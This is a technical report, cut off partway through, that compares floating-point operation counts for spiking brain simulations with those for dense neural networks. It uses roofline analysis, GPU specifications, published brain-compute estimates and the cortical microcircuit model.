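# Comparing FLOP Counts for Spiking Brain Emulation and Dense Neural Networks

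## What does a FLOP count measure, and what does it leave out?

Computer scientists often measure the size of a calculation in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two floating-point numbers, which a machine stores as a set of digits and an exponent, much as in scientific notation. People also use FLOPs per second for two quite different estimates of the computing power equivalent to a brain. An emulation estimate is the computing power needed to reproduce the brain's internal dynamics at a chosen level of detail, for example neuron by neuron and spike by spike. A functional anchor is the computing power sufficient to match what the brain does, whatever the internal mechanism, though people usually picture an artificial neural network like those behind current language models. The ratio of the two estimates is a reliable guide to how much more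 hardware emulation would need only if a FLOP requires about as much hardware in one kind of program as in the other.

### Totals, rates and peaks

A FLOP count is the total number of floating-point operations in a computation, while FLOP/s is the number performed per second. The total matters for a finite job such as training a network. A job that must run in real time, such as simulating one second of brain activity in one second, depends on the rate.

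The Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a European Commission report on measuring AI training, describes two ways to get a total FLOP count. The parameter-based method calculates it from the size of the network. The hardware-based method calculates it from the chips used and the hours they ran, so it also needs a figure for how much of the chips' capacity was in use.

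That figure is a fraction of peak FLOP/s, the most operations per second that a chip could do if its arithmetic units were never idle. The peak depends on the number format, because shorter numbers need smaller circuits. NVIDIA's June 2026 datasheet for Vera Rubin, its current generation of accelerators (chips that do many arithmetic operations in parallel), gives one Rubin GPU a peak of 33 trillion FLOP/s with 64-bit numbers, 130 trillion with 32-bit numbers, 4,000 trillion with 16-bit numbers and 17,500 trillion with 8-bit numbers. The largest figure on the sheet, 50,000 trillion with 4-bit numbers, is a "sparse" specification, which assumes that the weights contain zeros in a regular pattern that the chip can skip. (This is unrelated to the sparse activity of neurons.) The highest and lowest of these peaks differ by a factor of about 1,500, so a FLOP/s figure for a Rubin GPU is ambiguous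 unless it includes the format.

A chip's maximum FLOP/s also depends on the kind of instruction it runs. Kwack (2026), in *Roofline Performance Model*, a set of training slides from Argonne National Laboratory, gives three ceilings for an older NVIDIA chip, the Volta: 7.5 trillion FLOP/s if the program only adds 32-bit numbers, 15 trillion if every instruction fuses a multiplication with an addition, and about 100 trillion if the program consists of small 16-bit matrix products, for which the chip has special circuits called tensor cores. A program without matrix products cannot get near the third ceiling, however well it is written.

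Utilization is the number of useful operations a program performs per second, divided by the chip's peak FLOP/s. A programmer could simulate a mostly silent network of neurons by multiplying a full matrix by a list of mostly zeros. This would keep the arithmetic units very busy, but nearly all of their operations wouldn't count as useful because they would only multiply by zero.

### One dense layer

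A dense neural network is a stack of layers, and each layer is mostly a matrix product. Suppose a layer takes in $D$ numbers and puts out $F$ numbers. It holds a table of $D \times F$ weights. To get one output, the machine multiplies each input by its own weight and adds up the results, which takes $D$ multiplications and $D-1$ additions, or roughly $2D$ FLOPs. All $F$ outputs take $2DF$. If the machine handles a batch of $B$ inputs together, the layer is the product of a $B \times D$ matrix and a $D \times F$ matrix, and it costs

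$$2BDF \ \text{FLOPs}.$$

A layer with $D = F = 8{,}192$, a plausible width for a large language model, has 67 million weights and requires 134 million FLOPs per input. Each output also goes through a simple nonlinear function, but people usually ignore it because it takes only a few operations per output, compared with about 16,000 for the sum.

A dense neural network suits a parallel chip because it uses every weight in every pass and the order of the work is known before the input arrives. The chip can therefore fetch weights from memory in long unbroken runs.

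### One spiking neuron

Biological neurons hold a voltage across their outer membrane and send one another brief electrical pulses, called spikes, through junctions called synapses. The simplest standard model of this is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. The online textbook Neuronal Dynamics, in *Integrate-And-Fire Models*, derives it from a circuit with a capacitor, which stores charge, and a resistor, through which the charge leaks away:

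$$\tau_m \frac{du}{dt} = -(u - u_{\text{rest}}) + R\,I(t)$$

Here $u$ is the voltage, $u_{\text{rest}}$ its resting value, $I(t)$ the incoming current and $R$ the leak resistance. The time constant $\tau_m$ is $R$ times the capacitance $C$. It is around 10 milliseconds for a typical neuron. With no input, the difference between $u$ and $u_{\text{rest}}$ shrinks to about 37% of its size every $\tau_m$. A short pulse carrying charge $q$ makes the voltage jump by $q/C$.

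The equation alone never produces a spike, so the model adds a rule that when $u$ reaches a threshold $\vartheta$, the neuron fires and its voltage resets to a lower value $u_r$. The voltage then follows the equation again. The model records only the time of the spike, not its shape. Real neurons rest at around −70 millivolts and fire at around −55. If each arriving spike adds half a millivolt (an illustrative figure), thirty spikes at nearly the same moment will fire the neuron. If the thirty are spread over a tenth of a second, most of the added voltage leaks away before it can reach the threshold.

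A program on a digital machine usually simulates the voltage in small time steps, updating every neuron at every step whether or not it has received input. Over a step of length $\Delta t$, it multiplies the excess voltage by $e^{-\Delta t/\tau_m}$, adds any input that has arrived, and compares the result with the threshold. Each update takes one multiplication, one addition and one comparison, though the comparison does not count as a FLOP under the definition above.

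Delivering a spike takes more work, because a cortical neuron has thousands of targets. For each target, the program has to look up which neuron it is and how strong the synapse is, fetch that neuron's running total of input, add the strength to it and write the total back. The delivery of one spike through one synapse is called a synaptic event. This part can be event-driven, meaning that the program touches a synapse only when a spike reaches it. A spike with 5,000 targets therefore requires 5,000 additions, at 5,000 places in memory that may lie far apart. *FeNN* (Aizaz, Knight and Nowotny, 2025) points out that no multiplication is needed, because a spike either arrives or doesn't and carries no value to multiply by.

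A FLOP count can capture little of the work a program does. On a processor that Aizaz and colleagues built for spiking neural networks, the part of the program that handles spikes has three instructions that move blocks of data for every one that does arithmetic on them. Many more instructions step through the list of spikes and work out where the weights are. The processor also works entirely in 16-bit fixed-point numbers, which are integers with an agreed place for the decimal point, so strictly it performs no floating-point operations. It still recognized spoken digits with 79.5% accuracy, against 79.6% for the same network in 32-bit floating point. A FLOP figure for such a program is, by a reasonable convention, the number of additions and multiplications it would do if it used floating point.

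### The roofline

The most common way to put memory back into the picture is the roofline model, which Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2008), in *Roofline*, proposed for the multicore processors of the time. Every program has to do some number of operations and move some number of bytes between the chip and its main memory. If the chip can do both at once, the running time is whichever of the two takes longer:

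$$\text{time} = \max\left(\frac{\text{FLOPs}}{\text{peak FLOP/s}},\ \frac{\text{bytes}}{\text{memory bandwidth}}\right)$$

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that the memory can supply. Dividing the FLOPs by this time gives the attainable speed:

$$\text{attainable FLOP/s} = \min\left(\text{peak FLOP/s},\ \text{arithmetic intensity} \times \text{memory bandwidth}\right)$$

Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a program performs per byte moved to or from memory. (Williams and colleagues prefer "operational intensity", which counts only traffic between main memory and the caches, the small, fast memories on the chip.) On a graph of speed against intensity, the roofline formula gives a line that rises and then goes flat. A program on the slope is memory-bound, meaning its speed is limited by how fast it can move data, while a program under the flat part is compute-bound,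 meaning it is limited by how fast the chip can do arithmetic.

The slope meets the flat top at the peak divided by the bandwidth. For the Rubin GPU, NVIDIA's June datasheet listed a bandwidth of 22 trillion bytes per second, but NVIDIA's newer product page lists 19.2 trillion, with the same peaks. The table uses the newer figure. Its last column is calculated from NVIDIA's numbers and assumes that the full peak and bandwidth are available.

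| Number format | Peak (trillion FLOP/s) | Intensity below which the chip waits for data (FLOP per byte) |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 33 | 1.7 |
| 32-bit | 130 | 6.8 |
| 16-bit | 4,000 | 208 |
| 8-bit | 17,500 | 911 |

With the older bandwidth figure, the 16-bit threshold would be 182. A 13% cut in memory bandwidth therefore makes the chip harder to keep busy without changing the FLOP count or the peak FLOP/s.

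With 16-bit numbers, each weight in the dense layer takes 2 bytes. For a single input, this chip has to read 134 million bytes of weights to do 134 million FLOPs, an intensity of about 1. Reading the weights takes 7 microseconds and the arithmetic takes 0.03, so the attainable speed is 19 trillion FLOP/s, about half a percent of peak. With a batch of inputs, the chip can read each weight once and use it for all of them, which raises the intensity. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter in the online textbook How To Scale Your Model, published in 2025 by Jacob Austin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, shows that the intensity of a 16-bit matrix product is roughly equal to the batch size as long as the batch is small compared with the layer's width. By the exact formula, this layer becomes compute-bound on a Rubin at about 220 inputs. With 1,024 inputs, the intensity is around 800, well above the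 level needed to be compute-bound.

Many useful programs cannot raise their intensity this way. Kwack's example is a loop that multiplies one list of numbers by a constant and adds it to another. It does 2 FLOPs for every 24 bytes moved, an intensity of 0.083 FLOPs per byte, and longer lists do not raise it. On a Rubin with 64-bit numbers, the loop could reach 1.6 trillion FLOP/s, or 5% of the 64-bit peak. Williams and colleagues give an intensity of 0.17 to 0.25 for multiplying a sparse matrix, one made up mostly of zeros, by a list of numbers, which is fairly similar to delivering spikes. Spiking simulation also has low intensity, and Aizaz and colleagues report that it easily saturates a GPU's memory bandwidth while leaving the arithmetic units under-used.

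Buying a processor with a higher peak FLOP/s does not necessarily make a program run faster. Williams and colleagues compared AMD's Opteron X2 with its successor, the Opteron X4, which had slightly more than four times the peak FLOP/s but the same memory bandwidth. The corner of the roofline moved from an intensity of about 1 to 4.4, so programs with an intensity below 1 should run no faster on the new chip.

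The roofline is a generous upper bound on performance. It assumes that memory delivers data at full bandwidth, which is reasonable for long contiguous reads but not for thousands of scattered ones. It also doesn't account for the time chips spend sending data to one another, or for whether the data fit in memory.

### When two counts are commensurable

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) is probably the most careful attempt at a brain estimate in FLOP/s. Carlsmith assumes that memory, bandwidth and other resources are adequate, and warns that the estimates alone therefore can't show which actual computers would be good enough. The operation count can also depend partly on the computer running the simulation. Carlsmith mentions a brain-scale simulation that the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran without the 10,000 terabytes needed to store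 its synaptic weights. The program had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step, which took extra operations.

Carlsmith defends the unit by arguing that once everything else is in place, the machine still has to perform the operations. That seems right, and it makes a correct FLOP/s count a lower bound on the peak FLOP/s the machine needs. But dividing one lower bound by another doesn't give a lower bound on the ratio of the actual requirements. If one job needs at least 100 chips and another at least 10, the first might still need fewer chips than the second, or a thousand times more.

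In this report, two FLOP counts are commensurable for a purpose if equal counts imply roughly equal machines, time or cost. Two counts can both be correct without being commensurable, because a count is correct if it gives the number of operations its program performs, which can be checked for each program separately.

Two jobs with the same FLOP count can have very different running times, even on the dense layer alone. By the roofline, a Rubin takes 34 microseconds to run 1,024 inputs through the layer in one batch. If the same inputs have to run one at a time, because each depends on the answer to the one before, the job takes about 7.2 milliseconds, assuming the chip has to read the weights afresh each time (as it would in a network with many such layers). That is 208 times as long, though both jobs take 137 billion FLOPs and use the same weights on the same chip.

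"For a purpose" matters as well. Someone who wants to compare two algorithms on paper may find FLOP counts perfectly commensurable. Someone who wants to know what to buy needs the number of chips, which, if memory capacity is not the constraint, is

$$N = \frac{C}{P \times U}$$

where $C$ is the FLOP/s that the job requires, $P$ the peak of one chip and $U$ the utilization. If two jobs have the same $C$ and run on the same chip, the numbers of chips they need differ by exactly the ratio of their utilizations. At 40% and 1%, to pick two numbers for illustration, one job needs forty times as many chips as the other. Tolerance comes into it too: a factor of forty would ruin a budget, but it might hardly matter to a forecaster whose brain estimate is already uncertain by a factor of ten thousand.

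Comparing an emulation estimate with a functional anchor requires knowing how much utilization differs between a spiking simulation and a dense network, and how much of that difference remains when each runs on the hardware that suits it best.

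## What do the published brain-compute figures count?

Published estimates of the brain's computing power run from $10^{12}$ to $10^{28}$ FLOP/s, according to AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, a survey by a research group that studies the future of AI. A good part of the spread is disagreement about biology, since nobody knows how much of the detail inside a neuron matters. But the people who made the estimates also counted different things, and many of them weren't counting floating-point operations to begin with. The usual method is to multiply the number of synapses by an average firing rate. One author calls each unit of the result a synaptic operation, another a calculation, another a few bits, and later surveys convert them all to FLOP/s where they can. (AI Impacts also has a figure that it converts from the rate at which signals cross the brain's connections.)

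Carlsmith reviews nine estimates of this kind, ranging from about $10^{12}$ to $10^{17}$, and finds that they differ mainly in the number of synapses and the firing rate. The estimates are not independent evidence, because all nine treat a spike at a synapse as the unit of computation and would all be wrong if that is a mistake.

### Emulation, level by level

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom wrote *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008) at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They wanted to predict when someone could afford a computer able to run a human brain in real time. They didn't know how much detail an emulation would need, so they worked through a series of levels, from groups of neurons down to single molecules, and at each level multiplied three numbers:

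$$\text{FLOP/s} = \text{entities} \times \text{FLOPs per entity per step} \times \text{steps per second}$$

An entity is anything whose state the program has to update, such as a connection between neurons or the concentration of one protein in one small part of a cell. The table gives the figures for a human brain.

| Level of detail | Entities | FLOPs per entity | Steps per second | Total FLOP/s | Memory (terabytes) |
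|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | $10^{13}$ connections | 1 | $10^2$ | $10^{15}$ | 50 |
| Spiking neural network | $10^{15}$ connections | 10 | $10^3$ | $10^{18}$ | 8,000 |
| Electrophysiology | $10^{15}$ compartments with 10 variables each | $10^3$ per millisecond per compartment | $10^4$ | $10^{22}$ | 10,000 |
| Metabolome (small molecules) | $10^{18}$ | $10^3$ | $10^4$ | $10^{25}$ | $10^6$ |
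| Proteome (proteins) | $10^{19}$ | $10^3$ | $10^4$ | $10^{26}$ | $10^7$ |
| States of protein complexes | $10^{20}$ | $10^3$ | $10^4$ | $10^{27}$ | $10^8$ |
| Locations of protein complexes | $10^{21}$ | $10^3$ | $10^6$ | $10^{30}$ | $10^9$ |
| Single molecules | $10^{25}$ | $10^3$ | $10^{15}$ | $10^{43}$ | $3 \times 10^{14}$ |

In an informal poll at a workshop on brain emulation, the consensus was that emulation requires a level of detail somewhere between the spiking network and the metabolome. Carlsmith notes that the attendees were not a random sample.

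In the spiking row, an operation is part of the work of updating one connection for one millisecond. The program does this work whether or not a spike has arrived, so $10^{15}$ connections and 1,000 steps make $10^{18}$ updates per second. The printed total leaves room for only one FLOP per update, though the row itself specifies ten. Carlsmith noticed the mismatch: the row's inputs multiply to $10^{19}$. (With neurons as the entities, of which there are $10^{11}$, they would multiply to $10^{15}$.)

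The ten FLOPs probably come from the cost of a simple neuron. Sandberg and Bostrom reproduce a list by Izhikevich, who put the integrate-and-fire neuron at 5 FLOPs per millisecond and his own model, which imitates many more firing patterns, at 13. His figures cover only the cell body and leave out the synapses and the dendrites, the branches where a neuron receives most of its input. Ten FLOPs for a connection therefore seems to be a guess, though a reasonable one.

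The electrophysiology row has a problem with units of time. It describes neurons divided into compartments, short sections that each have their own voltage. The compute per compartment matches that of the Hodgkin-Huxley model, which tracks the ion channels that produce a spike. Izhikevich's figure for that model is 1,200 FLOPs per millisecond, or 120 for each step of 0.1 milliseconds. For $10^{15}$ compartments, that is $1.2 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP/s. The table has $10^{22}$, apparently because Sandberg and Bostrom multiplied the FLOPs per millisecond by the number of tenths of a millisecond in a second. In an appendix, they give $10^{15}$ Hodgkin-Huxley compartments a total of $1.2 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP/s, which is actually the number of FLOPs for one millisecond of activity. The same document therefore contains two figures for nearly the same model that differ by a factor of about 8,000.

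These problems matter little for the roadmap. Sandberg and Bostrom call their inputs "quite debatable" and point out that a factor of ten moves a predicted date by only about five years. The problems matter more when someone divides one of these totals by another estimate and treats the result as a measurement.

Sandberg and Bostrom also give figures for actual simulations, but in a different unit, the machine's capacity per synapse. In 2006 Djurfeldt and colleagues simulated 22 million neurons and 11 billion synapses on an IBM supercomputer. Sandberg and Bostrom divide the machine's nominal 11.5 trillion FLOP/s by the number of synapses and get 1,045 FLOP/s per synapse, though the program may have performed far fewer operations. The machine also took 5,942 seconds to simulate one second, so running in real time at the same efficiency would take about 6 million FLOP/s of capacity per synapse,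 compared with 1,000 in the spiking row. Some of the difference comes from a more detailed model and some from hardware that wasn't doing useful arithmetic, but these figures don't show how much comes from each.

### The 2025 update

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) replaced the long list of levels with two specific models. The simple model has leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, and synapses whose effect on the receiving neuron rises and then fades (an "alpha function"). The moderately complex model divides each neuron into five Hodgkin-Huxley compartments and uses Tsodyks-Markram synapses, in which each spike draws on a pool of resources that takes time to refill, so a synapse can weaken with heavy use.

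Zanichelli and colleagues use a method from a 2014 paper by Skocik and Long. They count the arithmetic operations in the equations for a neuron and a synapse, then multiply by the number of each in the brain. They assume 16-bit operations, and in the main version they also assume that every neuron and synapse is updated at every time step, typically 0.1 milliseconds. The project's website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, lists the requirements as about $10^{19}$ FLOP/s and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory for a human brain, and 5 to 10 times $10^{15}$ FLOP/s and 1 to 2 terabytes for a mouse brain. These rounded figures do not separate the simple model from the complex one.

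A rough calculation shows that nearly all of the operations in the human figure of $10^{19}$ FLOP/s must come from synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues put a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron at 4 to 40 FLOPs per millisecond, so 86 billion of them need between $3 \times 10^{14}$ and $3 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP/s. Giving each neuron five Hodgkin-Huxley compartments, at Izhikevich's figure of 1,200 FLOPs per millisecond each, raises this to $5 \times 10^{17}$, a twentieth of the total. If the brain has $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ synapses and the program takes 10,000 steps per second, it performs $10^{18}$ to $10^{19}$ synapse updates per second, which leaves one to ten FLOPs for each update. A synapse that receives one spike per second receives it in one of those 10,000 steps. In the rest, the program either computes the decay of an earlier response or updates a synapse where nothing is happening.

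The 2025 figure is ten times the 2008 figure of $10^{18}$, but its time step is also one-tenth as long, so the increase need not reflect a changed view of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the total would fall by orders of magnitude if the program processed synapses only when spikes arrived.

Their models are also far from a complete brain. Neither model can form new memories, because both lack the long-term changes in synaptic strength that neuroscientists think underlie learning. Both also leave out neuromodulators (chemicals that alter the behavior of many neurons at once) and glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells). The count covers only the core equations, and Zanichelli and colleagues regard memory and the links between chips as tighter limits than arithmetic.

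### Carlsmith's mechanistic method

Carlsmith asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task that a human brain can perform. An answer to that is a functional anchor, since it doesn't matter how the machine performs the task. But the method he trusts most goes through the brain's own mechanisms. He reasons that a process inside a cell can affect what the brain does only by changing the signals that the cell sends to other cells. A model that reproduced those signals for every relevant cell could leave out the rest of the biology and still do what the brain does. He calls this the mechanistic method, and its formula is

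$$\text{FLOP/s} = \underbrace{S \times r \times c}_{\text{synapses}} + \underbrace{N \times d}_{\text{firing decisions}} + \text{learning} + \text{other signaling}$$

The last of the inputs below comes from Carlsmith's shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020).

| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| $S$, synapses in the brain | $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ |
| $r$, average spikes per second | 0.1 to 1 |
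| $c$, FLOPs per spike through a synapse | 1 to 100 |
| $N$, neurons in the brain | $10^{11}$ |
| $d$, FLOP/s per neuron to decide when it fires | 100 to 1,000,000 |

The terms for synapses and firing decisions each come to between $10^{13}$ and $10^{17}$ FLOP/s. Carlsmith suspects that the other two terms would not raise the total much. Chemical and electrical signals other than spikes are mostly slower, less precise or rarer. Various models of learning fit within the same range, though he considers learning a significant source of uncertainty.

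At the low end of the synapse term, Carlsmith counts one addition for each spike delivered and nothing for a silent synapse. He calls this the "sparse FLOPs assumption", and it is the main reason his synapse term is so far below the emulation estimates, which count operations for every synapse at every time step. The high end of 100 FLOPs covers a proposal by the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar, who allots 40 FLOPs to the way a synapse's response develops over about 20 milliseconds. The rest is a margin for whatever this simple picture leaves out.

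Carlsmith uses a lower firing rate than most earlier estimates, several of which used 100 spikes per second. He bases it mainly on the brain's energy limits. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that the cortex has enough energy for an average of only 0.16 spikes per second per neuron, and that an average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Experts whom Carlsmith consulted tended to assume 1 to 10. A true average of 10 would multiply the high end of the synapse term by ten.

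The FLOPs in the synapse term are also low-precision. Carlsmith cites evidence that a synapse stores a few bits and that a neuron's voltage has a resolution of 6 or 7 bits, and he guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be adequate. He doesn't specify the format after that, so his totals are quoted as plain FLOP/s. The format matters because the Rubin GPU's peak 8-bit throughput is 135 times its peak 32-bit throughput.

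Compute for firing decisions is counted differently, because the program usually updates every neuron at every time step. The brain has thousands of times more synapses than neurons, but these updates roughly cancel that difference, since a neuron that fires less than once per second may need 1,000 updates in that time. The neuroscientist Barak Pearlmutter told Carlsmith that he expected the compute for firing decisions to be negligible because synapses so outnumber neurons. However, at 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP/s per neuron, Izhikevich's range for integrate-and-fire models, $10^{11}$ neurons need $5 \times 10^{14}$ to $1.3 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP/s. At one FLOP per spike, that is about the same as the synapse term with the most spikes and about a hundred times the synapse term with the fewest.

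The treatment of silent synapses also affects how much compute dendrites appear to add. Carlsmith compares two models of a neuron with 1,000 inputs. One adds up all the inputs and applies a nonlinear function, which he counts as 10 FLOPs, for a total of 1,010. The other has ten dendritic branches that each add up 100 inputs and apply the function, after which the cell body adds the ten results and applies it once more, for a total of 1,120. The branches increase the total by 11%. But both totals include an addition for every input at every step. If each input receives one spike per second and a step lasts a millisecond, only one input is active per step on average. Without the additions for silent inputs, the totals fall to 11 and 121, so the branches increase the FLOP count elevenfold. Carlsmith accepts the general point and says that 100 or 1,000 such functions per neuron could raise his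 estimate by a similar factor.

Carlsmith also discusses a much higher figure. In 2020, Beniaguev and colleagues trained an artificial network to reproduce the output of a detailed model of one cortical neuron, millisecond by millisecond, and needed seven layers with 128 channels each. Carlsmith estimates that this network performs roughly 10 million multiply-and-add pairs per simulated millisecond, or $2 \times 10^{10}$ FLOP/s, which would come to $2 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP/s for the whole brain. A mechanistic estimate can therefore consist almost entirely of dense operations if a dense network stands in for each neuron. Carlsmith gives the result limited weight. A smaller network might do as well, and a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough once Beniaguev and colleagues removed one type of receptor from the neuron model.

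Carlsmith's median of about $10^{15}$ FLOP/s applies to one type of brain model. He separately considers it more likely than not that $10^{15}$ FLOP/s is enough to match human performance, given the right software, and less than 10% likely that more than $10^{21}$ FLOP/s is needed. He compares the exercise to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows that so many bricks are enough for a bridge, although a better design might need fewer.

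### Carlsmith's functional method

The functional method starts from an artificial system that already does the work of some part of the brain. Carlsmith takes the FLOP/s of that system and scales it up by the size of the whole brain relative to the part:

$$\text{FLOP/s for the brain} = \text{FLOP/s for the part} \times \frac{\text{size of the brain}}{\text{size of the part}}$$

Size can mean mass, volume, energy use, or the number of neurons or synapses. Depending on the measure, the brain is $10^3$ to $10^6$ times the size of the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue in the eye.

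| Part | Artificial system | FLOP/s for the part | Scale-up | FLOP/s for the brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | Edge and motion detection | $10^9$ | $10^3$ to $10^6$ | $10^{12}$ to $10^{15}$ |
| Retina | Deep networks that predict its spikes | $10^{13}$ to $10^{14}$ | $10^3$ to $10^6$ | $10^{16}$ to $10^{20}$ |
| Visual cortex | Image classifier | $10^{10}$ | 10 to 100 | $10^{11}$ to $10^{12}$ |

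The lowest retina estimate comes from the robotics researcher Hans Moravec, who assumed that the retina detects edges and motion. He counted calculations, which Sandberg and Bostrom list as millions of computer instructions per second, rather than FLOPs specifically. The retina also does things he didn't account for, for example anticipating movement and adapting to changes in light. Deep networks trained to predict the retina's output spikes need 10,000 to 100,000 times as many operations as Moravec allowed, and even they don't reproduce everything it does. Carlsmith is very unsure of these larger figures because they depend on the size of the image and on how the models would scale to the million or so output neurons of a human retina.

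For the visual cortex, Carlsmith uses EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier that takes about $10^9$ FLOPs per picture. People can recognize about ten images per second, so the network needs about $10^{10}$ FLOP/s to match that rate. Carlsmith puts the visual cortex at 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons, and scaling up to the whole brain on that basis gives the last entry in the table. That figure is too low as it stands, because the visual cortex does much more than sort pictures into 1,000 categories, and people still classify unfamiliar kinds of image better than networks of that period did. Carlsmith adds parameters to account for both, and takes his visual cortex estimates as weak evidence that the mechanistic range is not much too low.

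In all the deep networks, an operation is a multiplication or an addition inside a layer, much as in the dense layer described earlier. The network does essentially the same arithmetic for a street scene as for a blank wall, so the count is easy to check. It can still be large. The largest retina-based estimate is 1,000 times the top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range.

Eric Drexler's work also gives the figure $10^{15}$. He compared AI systems for vision, speech and translation with the parts of the brain that do similar work, and concluded, in a sentence quoted by AI Impacts, that machines at this scale exceed the brain's "basic functional capacity". His figure agrees with Carlsmith's median and may independently support it as an estimate of how much arithmetic is enough. However, the two figures count different operations, since Drexler's FLOPs are mostly dense, while many of Carlsmith's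 are single additions triggered by a spike.

### The idealization, and what happens without it

All of Carlsmith's figures assume adequate memory and bandwidth and negligible overheads. The only limit he sets is that memory and bandwidth not be absurdly abundant. With unlimited memory, a machine could look up a stored response to every possible input and do almost no calculation, so a FLOP/s requirement means little unless memory is also limited.

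The idealization is defensible for his purpose. He wanted a budget that would be big enough in principle, and his range covers four orders of magnitude, so a factor of ten for idle hardware would matter little. Memory systems also differ between machines, so it makes sense to estimate the arithmetic separately and account for the memory system later.

Carlsmith's employer, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), wanted the estimate to help forecast when advanced AI might arrive. Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil had made such forecasts by estimating when available computers would equal a brain. Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra drew on his analysis for her 2020 forecast, but used brain estimates as one input to calculate when training various AI systems would become feasible. Training a network involves running it many times, so the compute needed to train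 it is related to the compute needed to run it. Carlsmith's example is ResNet-152, an image classifier that takes about $10^{10}$ FLOPs to classify one picture and took about $10^{19}$ to train.

A forecast like this uses the brain figure to estimate the compute needed to run an artificial network that nobody has built yet. Accelerators are good at running such networks, but the forecast also requires assuming that a trained network needs about as many dense operations as a model of the brain needs sparse ones. The best evidence for that assumption comes from the functional method, to which Carlsmith gives less weight.

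Using the figure to choose a machine, despite Carlsmith's warning, can underestimate how many chips are needed. He compares his estimates with the NVIDIA V100, which he lists at about $10^{14}$ FLOP/s and \$10,000. At that speed, $10^{15}$ FLOP/s would take ten chips. But the V100, a Volta chip, reaches that speed only on small 16-bit matrix products. If the $10^{15}$ operations are separate 32-bit additions, for which Kwack's ceiling is 7.5 trillion FLOP/s, the work would take about 133 chips, even if none waits for data.

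On a newer chip, the wait for data matters far more. Suppose that each spike through a synapse requires one 8-bit addition and reading only the synapse's one-byte weight, and that memory always delivers at full speed. Then $10^{15}$ spikes through synapses per second use 6% of one Rubin GPU's 8-bit peak, but reading the weights takes the full bandwidth of 52 Rubins. To satisfy Carlsmith's idealization, a Rubin would need about 900 times the bandwidth it has. Batching inputs often lets a dense network run within the existing bandwidth. The idealization therefore distorts a dense count fairly little, but a sparse count based on it greatly understates the hardware needed.

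Dividing one published figure by another can also exaggerate how much more computing power it takes to emulate a brain than to match its performance. Sandberg and Bostrom's $10^{18}$ FLOP/s for a spiking network is 1,000 times Carlsmith's median. But if the $10^{15}$ connections in the roadmap's spiking network each receive 0.1 to 1 spike per second, as Carlsmith assumes, and each spike takes the ten FLOPs that Sandberg and Bostrom specify, the synapses need only $10^{15}$ to $10^{16}$ FLOP/s. Most of the $10^{18}$ FLOP/s would then go to updating synapses when no spike is arriving.

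## How many operations does one spiking network need?

The published brain estimates assume different numbers of neurons, synapses and spikes, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the algorithm. Counting the operations each algorithm needs for a single network with fixed parameters isolates that effect.

### The cortical microcircuit model

Neuroscientists test simulators on a standard network, the cortical microcircuit model, which Potjans and Diesmann published in 2014. It represents all the neurons under one square millimetre of cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) lists 77,169 neurons, about $3 \times 10^8$ synapses (3,880 per neuron on average) and a mean firing rate of 3.2 spikes per second. The standard time step is 0.1 milliseconds.

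The model has four layers of leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. Each layer contains an excitatory population, whose spikes raise the voltage of other neurons, and an inhibitory population, whose spikes lower it. Neurons are connected at random, with probabilities that depend on the two populations involved and come from anatomical and physiological data. Every neuron also receives random spikes that represent input from the rest of the brain.

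A spike in this model changes the receiving neuron's voltage gradually. According to *PyGeNN*, a paper on a GPU simulator, the spike adds the synapse's weight to an input current, which charges the membrane while decaying with a time constant of 0.5 milliseconds. *Performance Comparison of the Digital Neuromorphic Hardware SpiNNaker* gives an average excitatory weight of 87.8 picoamperes. A spike of that weight raises the voltage by about 0.15 millivolts at its peak, so about a hundred must arrive together to raise a neuron the 15 millivolts from rest to threshold. Each synapse also has its own delay, which averages 1.5 milliseconds for excitatory synapses and 0.75 milliseconds for inhibitory ones.

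*neuroAIx-Framework* describes the microcircuit as one of the smallest networks with a natural density of connections. Earlier models were scaled down, and *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) explains that the effect on their activity was uncertain. When the microcircuit first came out, simulating one second of its activity took several minutes, but the best simulators now run it faster than real time.

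### Four counts of the same second

The table gives four operation counts for one second of biological time, all calculated for this report. $N$ is the number of neurons, $K$ the number of synapses per neuron, $\nu$ the firing rate and $\Delta t$ the time step.

| What the count includes | Formula | Count per biological second |
|---|---|---|
| Synaptic events only | $NK\nu$ | $9.6 \times 10^8$ events |
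| Every neuron at every step, plus the events | $10N/\Delta t + NK\nu$ | $8.7 \times 10^9$ FLOPs |
| Every synapse at every step | $NK/\Delta t$ | $3.0 \times 10^{12}$ updates |
| The full matrix of possible connections at every step | $2N^2/\Delta t$ | $1.2 \times 10^{14}$ FLOPs |

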